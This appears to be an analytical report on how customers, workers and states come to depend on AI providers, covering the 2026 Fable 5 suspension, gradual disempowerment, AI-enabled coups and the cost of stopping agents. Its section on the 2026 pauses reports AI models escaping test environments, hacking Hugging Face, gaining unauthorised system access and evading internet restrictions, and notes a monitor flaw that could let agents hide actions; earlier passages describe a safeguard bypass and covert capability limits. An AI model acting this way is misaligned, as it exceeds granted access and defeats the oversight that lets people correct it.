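In June 2026 a US government order to Anthropic cut off customers around the world. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

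Americans lost access too, although the government's order did not require it. The law firm Steptoe explains that under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the order by switching off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

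The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that weaker models could do the same, and that the company's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had objected from the start that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

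The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. These were significantly worse for work that involved a lot of coding. But the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which is hardly long enough to dismiss staff or lose the ability to work with other tools. Switching would have been harder if the order had come a year later.

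The model was more restrictive when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these then went to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints about the blocked requests and about limits on how much of a subscription people could spend on Fable 5. Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July. That day, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access". Customers were evidently judging Anthropic by whether they could count on the model, as well as by how good it was.

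The government asked nothing of the users. Anthropic, which needed the government's permission to sell its best models, worked with officials on the new classifier and promised them expanded early access to important future models, dedicated staff, and computing power for testing. It had cooperated with the government before, so it might have offered some of this anyway. OpenAI also benefited, without having to do anything.

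### Changes that customers cannot see

Customers know at once when a provider suspends a model, but they may keep paying without noticing if the provider makes the model's answers worse. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as help with the systems used to train large models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

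Users learned of the restriction from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's safety testing. AI researchers protested within hours. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to violate its terms. Whatever the motive, hidden weakening differs from a threat, which can win a concession only if the customer knows what the provider might withhold. A provider that wants to slow a competitor may do better if the competitor never finds out.

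A hidden decline can also keep customers from leaving, because they compare alternatives with the service they think they are getting. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. They could see whether their programs still ran, but the bookkeeping firm might not discover a similar decline until the tax office wrote to it.

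The firm could run the same hundred old invoices through its agent every month and compare the results with entries that an accountant has checked. This would show whether the agent's work had generally declined or only seemed to. It would be much less useful for detecting a rare restriction. If 3 requests in 10,000 triggered the weaker answers at random, a test of 100 requests would have only about a 3% chance of including one.

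### A provider that ran short of money

Users can also lose an AI service because the provider can no longer pay its costs. Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. This US procedure lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or looks for a buyer.

Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in early 2025. By then its founders had left for Google and it had stopped developing its own models. PYMNTS reports that the company instead used open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, and that running them cost millions of dollars a month. The makers of an open model cannot take back copies others already have, so they had little power over Character.AI. But it still needed computers to run the models, and had to pay their suppliers every month.

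Character.ai had other difficulties besides the cost of computing. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company had settled lawsuits by families who claimed that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, and several states had also sued it. There is no reported evidence that a computing supplier cut it off.

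Disney agreed to pay $20 million, which CBS News describes as the price of a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property and Engadget's *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy* describes as an opening bid for some of the company's assets. Character.AI expected to complete a sale by early December. Its service stayed open in the meantime, but could close if no buyer came forward.

Nobody was using this possibility to get concessions from the users, who could do little about it. They could export their data, but they couldn't continue a conversation with a character from a transcript. The company's privacy policy also allows it to disclose chats in connection with a sale. A buyer might therefore acquire records of private conversations, and with them the advantage that Dorri and Zwick describe, even if it then shut the characters down.

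### How the outcomes compare with the theory

In the bargaining models, people with good alternatives and time to prepare should concede less. The main cases differed considerably in both respects.

| What customers relied on | Notice before losing it | Main alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5, other companies' chatbots | Back within days for subscribers, retired six months later |
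| Claude in Windsurf | Less than five days | Gemini, customers' own Anthropic accounts | Back after the sale to OpenAI fell through |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | Claude, Cursor's own models | Never cut off, new contract with stronger protections |
| Claude at the Department of Defense | Up to six months, set by the Department | OpenAI's and other companies' models | Department replaces Claude, Anthropic keeps its restrictions |
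| Claude Fable 5 | None | GPT-5.5, older Claude models | Back after about 18 days with tighter safeguards |

Cursor's case comes closest to what the theory predicts. Cursor had good alternatives and eleven weeks to prepare, OpenAI had revenue to lose, and the two made a deal before OpenAI carried out its threat. Windsurf had only a few days to find replacements. The contrast between the two cases fits the finding that what a party has during a dispute can matter more than what it could find eventually. But Cursor also had a far richer owner, so the longer notice may not explain the difference.

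In Nash's model, bargainers know each other's preferences, so they always reach a deal if both can gain from one. OpenAI apparently did not know its users' preferences in August 2025. Falcone and Castelfranchi's point about false beliefs therefore applies to the stronger party as well. A provider that underestimates how much people need a model may withdraw it without wanting anything from them, and learn only afterwards that it also depends on them.

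In other cases, there may have been no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose the Department's business was worth 200 to Anthropic, but dropping the restrictions would have done Anthropic 300 worth of harm through lost staff, lost customers and damage to its principles. If the Department would have paid at most 50 extra to remove the restrictions, no price could have satisfied both. The theory then predicts that they will part, however much the Department depends on Claude. There may also have been no acceptable deal with Windsurf, because Anthropic expected any deal to benefit its main competitor.

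The providers and the government disagreed over who could own a customer, what the military could do with a model, and which requests a model should refuse. None of the providers publicly demanded a higher price.

The Fable 5 suspension involved three parties, so a two-party bargaining model does not fit it. Users depended on Anthropic, Anthropic depended on the government's permission, and the government negotiated only with Anthropic. Even users with a good contract would have lost access, because Anthropic could not promise them what the government could forbid.

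### Disputes that never become public

News reports probably make it look easier for customers to leave a provider than it is. Suppose a provider makes an unwelcome demand of 100 firms. Ninety cannot manage without its agent, so they agree and say nothing. The other ten have alternatives and refuse, and the provider cuts them off. Reporters would hear about the ten, and readers might conclude that customers usually have alternatives. The ninety firms over which the provider has the most power would not appear in any collection of withdrawals.

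Small customers are also less likely to attract attention. Cursor belonged to one of the world's best-known businessmen, and the Department of Defense has its own spokesmen. A firm of forty people that accepts worse terms might tell no one outside the firm, and its contract might forbid disclosure.

Much of what outsiders know about motives comes from the parties themselves. Anthropic had reason to call Amazon's findings minor, and Cursor had reason to call OpenAI's models a small part of its traffic. Court records are somewhat more reliable because each side can challenge the other's evidence, but few disputes reach a court. No one can test whether OpenAI would have restored GPT-4o in August 2025 without the protests.

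Researchers could avoid some of these problems by starting from contracts rather than disputes. They could take all the firms due to renew with one provider in a given year, ask each beforehand how long it would need to replace the agent, and then compare the terms the firms accepted. If firms that needed longer paid more, or agreed to give up more of their data, this would reveal the provider's power even if the provider never withdrew anything.

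## Arguments about society: what people lose when others no longer depend on them

The customers in these disputes risked losing something they needed, but people can also lose power when others stop needing them. The bookkeeping firm once relied on its three bookkeepers. Because they were hard to replace, they could ask for a raise or refuse to hide a payment. When the firm turned to the agent, it became less dependent on the bookkeepers and more dependent on the agent's provider.

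Power is a property of relations, so the same theory covers both changes. Workers have some power over employers who need their labour, taxpayers over governments that need their money, and soldiers over rulers who need their obedience. If AI agents supply these things instead, that power shrinks, even if the agents always obey.

Suppose a clerk's work is worth 60 a year to her employer, who would get 20 without her, and she could earn 30 elsewhere. The gain from employing her is 60 − 20 − 30 = 10. If they split it equally, her wage is 30 + 5 = 35. An agent that does her job rather badly raises the employer's alternative to 28, and her wage falls to 31. Then other employers adopt agents, and her best offer elsewhere drops to 10. The gain is now 60 − 28 − 10 = 22, and her wage is 10 + 11 = 21. If agents improve until the employer can get 55 without her, the two alternatives add up to 65, which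 is more than her work is worth, and the job ends.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems can't run without human participation. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also just by taking part. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

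People are both the workers and the customers in an economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product, and pay for labour has been about 60% of it for over a century. If agents do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the agents. Households then have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what households want.

Dependence on agents can grow without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people checking every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. A student who expects agents to take over a profession has little reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes agents more necessary.

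Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated police and weapons could replace people who might refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. Protests would have less effect on a government that could predict and prevent them.

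The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep an idea going even if it only harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could do without people.

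If the economy were failing people, voters in a healthy state could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have to rely on the state's good behaviour just as they lost their influence over it.

A government that regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation also gains control over what they hear about the government. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the government, but it would also make policy easier to influence by manipulating voters. Companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

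### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future in which states and companies no longer depend on ordinary people with life in countries that live on oil. They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Software companies gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because they were competing to hire them. Similarly, a government that taxes salaries gains from good schools and reliable courts.

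A "rentier state" gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil. It needs enough trained people to get the oil to the port, but earns little by educating everyone else. Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any job) to put other governments in this position. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

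They think AI would be worse than oil in two ways. Oil states still need people to run the industry, the army and the ministries, but AI might replace those people. A government whose oil will run out also has a reason to develop other businesses, whereas AI would not run out.

However, oil states differ greatly in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

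Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, arguing that rulers who fear a revolt spend on welfare to prevent one. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolts harmless. Drago and Laine's forecast for autocracies therefore depends as much on this assumption as on where rulers get their money.

### Seizing power with few helpers

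Neglect can happen without anyone planning it, but a small group could also seize power deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that this could happen once the group no longer needed many others to cooperate. Coups have needed soldiers to occupy the capital, technicians to keep communications running and officials to carry out orders afterwards. Any of them could refuse, stall or warn somebody.

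A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build AI systems might give them a loyalty that their users don't know about. Or only a few people might have access to the most capable AI.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer helpers. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of giving it away. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90%. The first figure is far too low as a forecast, since real soldiers watch what the others are doing and many coups have succeeded, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

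### Who gains when people are no longer needed

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with agents run by a company depends on one provider instead of thousands of soldiers. The provider can refuse, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, though the Department quickly turned to OpenAI.

Three different shifts in power can follow from the use of agents, and they call for different protection:

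| What happens | Who gains power | What would protect the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| A firm cannot manage without its agent | The provider, or whoever commands it | Another provider, or staff who can do the work |
| An agent withholds work for its own ends | The agent | Being able to replace or stop it |
| Employers and governments stop needing people | Employers, owners and rulers | Another reason for them to heed people |

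Competition between providers helps in the first case, because a cheap rival protects the bookkeeping firm from its provider, but it can do harm in the third, because low prices make it easier to dismiss the clerk.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar distinction. He worries that a few AI companies could cut off a whole country from critical applications, and says this danger depends on how well those companies are shielded from competitors. He also worries that owners of capital will no longer need workers, and so will lose their reason to support public schools or a basic income. This second danger does not depend on a lack of competition. He describes his whole scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

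All these arguments assume that the agents obey somebody. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that AI able to run an entire economy would already be beyond anyone's control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and few people would be left to keep the systems in check. If these commenters are right, the owners and plotters would soon be as powerless as everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues allow that either a small group of people or the AI systems themselves could gain power, while Drago and Laine expect people to stay in charge of the AI at least for a while.

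### Whether oil income weakens democracy

Drago and Laine base much of their case on oil states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example. Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil has done to democracy.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that most earlier studies covered short periods and could not rule out lasting differences between countries. A country's history or culture, for example, might explain both its reliance on oil and its dictatorship. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, so that differences that never change could not explain the results. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

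Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and that money went to the governments instead.

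When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found a strong effect after that date. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The ratio was five to one when the threshold for significant production was $500 per person instead of $100.

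Andersen and Ross also rejected the count of 53 states, because judging the effect of oil requires comparing these states with countries that don't have much of it. Most of the 53 had become more democratic over time, but countries without much oil had progressed much further.

Their reply is persuasive because the effect appears when the theory predicts it should, once governments rather than foreign companies received the money. Country comparisons still can't rule out the effects of other changes after 1980. For example, many oil producers are in the Middle East, which may have stayed authoritarian for reasons unrelated to oil while other regions democratized. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the wider research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, though he was not neutral, having taken part in the dispute.

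Cause and effect may also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. If war destroys a country's factories, oil makes up a larger share of the remaining economy. Andersen and Ross largely avoid this problem by measuring oil production per person instead of oil's share of the economy.

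The evidence mostly concerns dictatorships that survive, but many readers of Drago and Laine will live in democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and its public fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

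Writers on AI sometimes overstate how alike oil states are. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality.

The change in the 1970s also suggests a limit to the comparison. If agents run by an American company replace workers in another country, that country's government loses income tax without gaining the profits. It becomes poorer, but unlike an oil-rich government, it is not free to ignore its citizens. The comparison fits better where a government can tax the AI companies or owns a share of them.

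The steps of the larger argument therefore have quite different support:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People whom others can easily replace get worse terms | Bargaining theory, experiments with people |
| Autocracies with oil income last longer | Data on countries, strongest since about 1980 |
| States extended rights because they needed taxpayers and soldiers | An interpretation of history |
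| AI income would affect governments as oil income does | Analogy |
| Automated forces would obey where people might refuse | Reasoning about how coups work |
| Losses in the economy, state and culture reinforce one another | Historical examples, without measurement |

### Resistance and the vote

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to form their own ideas of what AI means for them, organise and fight, possibly before the technology can do what they fear. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He argues that this resistance makes futures other than steady decline possible, but does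 not promise a good outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that people would have to resist through governments and media that are under the same pressure. The timing of resistance seems to matter more, because a strike costs an employer a lot while the strikers are hard to replace, and very little once agents can take over their work the next morning. Jedlička's objection is therefore convincing for the early stages, but less so for a society that has already automated its factories and police.

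The influence people have as voters does not obviously depend on their being useful. Pensioners in democracies receive large payments although most no longer work, and politicians are careful not to offend them. But younger workers expect to grow old and would have to support their parents without pensions, so pensioners don't rely only on their own votes.

A vote also takes effect only if officials and soldiers act on the result. Norway's voters have kept control of their country's enormous oil income, but its police and army are made up of people. If AI agents did that work, the outcome of a disputed election could depend on whose orders the agents followed.

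Even then, the loss might not be final. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It points out that dependence need not lead to this. Citizens who rely on agents for nearly everything could still change course if their elections decide who commands the agents.

### Owning capital and relying on the law

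People who lose their wages might live on shares in the companies that replace them. This would keep them fed, but they might still lose influence if their wealth grows more slowly than the economy, which is a form of relative disempowerment. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5% a year while an automated economy grows by 30%. After ten years the family is about 1.6 times as rich and the economy is nearly 14 times as large, so the family's share of it has fallen by 88%.

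Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* predicts nearly the opposite, that AI could permanently freeze today's power structures because people without capital would have no way to rise. The two forecasts differ on whether today's rich would keep their power, but people who own nothing have little reason for hope under either. Governments could give everyone shares, although people would again be relying on the state, which would also have to protect those shares against richer owners.

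The law could reserve some decisions for people or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such rules but expect them to work mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't, so Kulveit and colleagues consider international coordination necessary. People may also find it harder to use the law at all if AI systems draft and interpret it in ways that nobody can follow without another AI system.

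### Personal AI representatives

Another proposal is to give each person an AI representative that negotiates and argues on their behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing them, but one of its co-authors argues in the forum post *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they would help only a little.

The post points out that corporations and states will have AI representatives too, and can afford more computing power for them. An individual can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company can think only as well as the people in it. That limit would disappear if the company's AI were much more capable than the individual's. A company's agents can also work together towards one goal, while the representatives of a million citizens would each follow different instructions.

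In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments, the stronger of two OpenAI models got more than half of the gain in either role, which gives some support to the first point. But the weaker model's side still got a substantial share, so a cheap representative may be much better than none.

One reader of the post proposed a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful representative and the representatives debate under fixed rules. This would deal with the inequality, but only if the government agreed to set up the assembly and obey it. Another reader argued that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than people do. The post concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. People would also need to trust whoever runs the representatives.

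### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that would replace some of the revenue governments lose when agents take over people's work. It would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers usually charge for. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills a dollar for tokens would owe ten cents. Because the tax is due where people use the AI, countries without their own AI companies would also receive money.

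Providers could understate how many tokens they sold, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to count them. If counting fails, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from the inside. Models that people run on their own computers remain an unsolved problem. Irwin and colleagues also discuss the objections that the tax could discourage innovation and that countries with leading AI companies could block it. They want governments to pass the tax early, while those governments still have a reason to care about their citizens.

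The proposed tax would not discourage businesses from replacing workers with agents. To avoid distorting investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt services that one business sells to another. The tax could raise money from a person who uses a chatbot at home, but the bookkeeping firm would pay nothing extra for its agent and so would be no more likely to keep its bookkeepers.

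Tax revenue from AI does not necessarily give a government a reason to serve its people. Suppose the government pays a citizen 100 a month, and she spends 20 of it on AI services taxed at 10%. The government gets 2 back, so it would save 98 by stopping the payments. If she earned the 100 herself, the government would collect the same 2 without paying her, and it would lose revenue if she became poor. The tax therefore keeps the state partly dependent on its citizens as long as they have incomes of their own.

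In their summary of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine aim to preserve those incomes through technology that keeps people economically relevant and through stronger democratic institutions. Employers and governments would then still depend on people. But an employer who can get the clerk's work done for less by an agent has no reason to choose such technology unless customers, laws or taxes provide one.

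## Keeping the ability to stop or leave: the argument and the rules

Firms and governments that rely on AI agents usually keep the right to switch them off, but the more they depend on the agents, the more they lose by doing so. As a result, people who would once have stopped an agent at the first sign of trouble may let it run.

### The cost of stopping

Suppose an operator suspects that an agent is about to cause serious harm. Stopping it makes sense under this condition:

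probability of harm × loss from the harm > cost of stopping

If the harm would cost 1,000 and stopping the agent costs 10, the operator should stop it once the probability of harm passes 1%. If stopping it costs 200, the probability has to pass 20%. The switch works equally well in both cases, but the second operator would be right to keep running an agent with a 10% chance of causing the harm.

The bookkeeping firm's cost of stopping is the loss it would suffer without a deal in the bargaining examples. A year without the agent would cost the firm 30 while it still had its bookkeepers and 80 after it let them go. If the agent might make an error that costs 1,000, the firm's threshold for stopping the agent rises from 3% to 8%. So the dismissals that raised the provider's price also gave the managers a reason to tolerate more risk.

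The formula assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If the agent has already sent half of the mistaken payments, switching it off saves only 500, and the threshold doubles to 16%. An operator with a high threshold also tends to wait for more evidence, and the harm may occur in the meantime.

The person who decides may not bear all the harm. Suppose a company would pay the full cost of stopping but only part of the loss, because the rest falls on its customers or on strangers:

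| Share of the 1,000 loss that the company bears | Threshold if stopping costs 10 | Threshold if stopping costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1% | 20% |
| Half | 2% | 40% |
| A tenth | 10% | Never stops |

In the last case the company would lose 100 from the harm and 200 from stopping, so it would let the agent run even if it were certain of the harm. Making the company liable for the whole loss would bring its threshold back to 20%.

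A provider may also stop an agent too early. Suppose it would lose only 10 in fees by switching off an agent that hospitals use, while the hospitals would lose another 190. If the provider expects to be blamed for an accident, it may switch the agent off when the probability of an accident is 1%, which is far too early once the hospitals' losses are counted.

### Two versions of the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could make it harder for a whole economy to stop using AI. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI sets the pace of business, other companies need more of it to keep up, and the work becomes too complex for people to manage. People then lose the skills they would need to take over again. The paper compares the result to power grids, which nobody can shut off without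 immense losses. It predicts that armed forces will also come to depend on AI, since a force without it would be outmatched.

People can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, as Kulveit and colleagues also describe. A company that considers only its own savings when it adopts AI ignores how this makes AI harder for its competitors to refuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI systems would end up with effective control, but the harm from stopping them is not enough to establish this. A country that would suffer badly if it switched off its power grid is not ruled by the grid, although whoever runs the grid may have a great deal of power. AI systems would gain control only if they also made the important decisions and people could not correct them. People can also limit the harm from a shutdown. Hospitals keep generators in case the grid fails, and engineers can cut power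 to one district without cutting it to the whole country.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, argues more cautiously that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures can all make stopping easier, so the analysis does not treat this outcome as inevitable.

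It also lists what people need to intervene. They must notice the problem, find its source, have the authority to act, and be able to isolate the right component. It also matters how much other work depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. The list has no weights or measurements, so it can't be used to calculate how controllable a particular system is, but it does show why an off switch may not be enough. If the bookkeeping agent has sent a false tax return and the tax office's software has already acted on it, switching off the agent will not stop the fine.

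### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet.

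Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries out actions and receives rewards for good results.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for one large run | Smaller training runs and tests, customer products |
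| Anthropic, August | Security tests of unreleased models, riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of the training, less for internal tests | Other training, customer products |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Apparently customer products |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then decided case by case which work could resume.

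OpenAI slowed its Astra model for a different reason. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI acted on a possibility, which is consistent with the formula when a loss would be large. It had committed to the rule before it knew what a delay would cost.

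Anthropic had already paused some of its work in the spring, despite the disruption. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month in April. Its reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped working on most new features.

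The September pause at OpenAI was the broadest. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company would not resume until it had verified a fix and tested the system further, and that it gave up training the model involved. OpenAI resumed training its other models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as restarting training and "internal inference" (its own use of the models), so customers seem to have kept their access throughout.

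These pauses mostly affected the companies themselves, which had to idle projects, reassign engineers and delay releases. Customers waited longer for new models and features but kept the agents they were already using. The staff may have lost more. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using coding agents every day, and that use would have cost a customer more than $600 a day. The figure indicates heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much research the staff could have done without the agents.

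The pauses show that an AI company can stop valuable work for days or weeks, even with competitors close behind. They are weaker evidence about services on which hospitals or banks rely, because a training run can usually continue from a saved copy. In February, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model and resumed from an earlier version. A hospital cannot restore a patient to an earlier condition after an interruption in care, and a bank that stops payments for 11 days may lose most of its customers.

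Outsiders also had little reason to resist. If OpenAI had stopped an agent that ran payrolls for ten thousand firms, those firms, their employees and perhaps a few government ministers would have complained within hours. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June did interrupt a public service, but customers had hardly begun to rely on it.

The companies may have left their customer products running because stopping them would have cost more than pausing research, or because the products were less dangerous. Models in research ran with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Since either reason would explain the decision, we can't infer from the pauses how OpenAI would act if a widely used service became dangerous.

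### Smaller and faster stops

Stopping a single task is much less disruptive than stopping a whole service, so an operator can do it on weaker evidence. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the suspicious action, ends that task and alerts a person, while other tasks continue.

Under a rule OpenAI adopted, if its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which helps when the people in charge are reluctant to interrupt useful work.

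OpenAI estimated that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also warned that Astra's safeguards might stop harmless tasks by mistake, especially long ones. Users of ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software stops. If that task is the payroll, the company needs to know which employees the agent has already paid.

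An automatic stop only works on behaviour that its monitor can detect. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used this weakness to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

### Making it easier to leave

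Some laws reduce dependence by protecting customers' alternatives. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to move to another provider or to their own computers. A provider may require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically unfeasible. It must also hand over the customer's data. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge only what the switch costs it, and from that date it may not charge for the switch at all.

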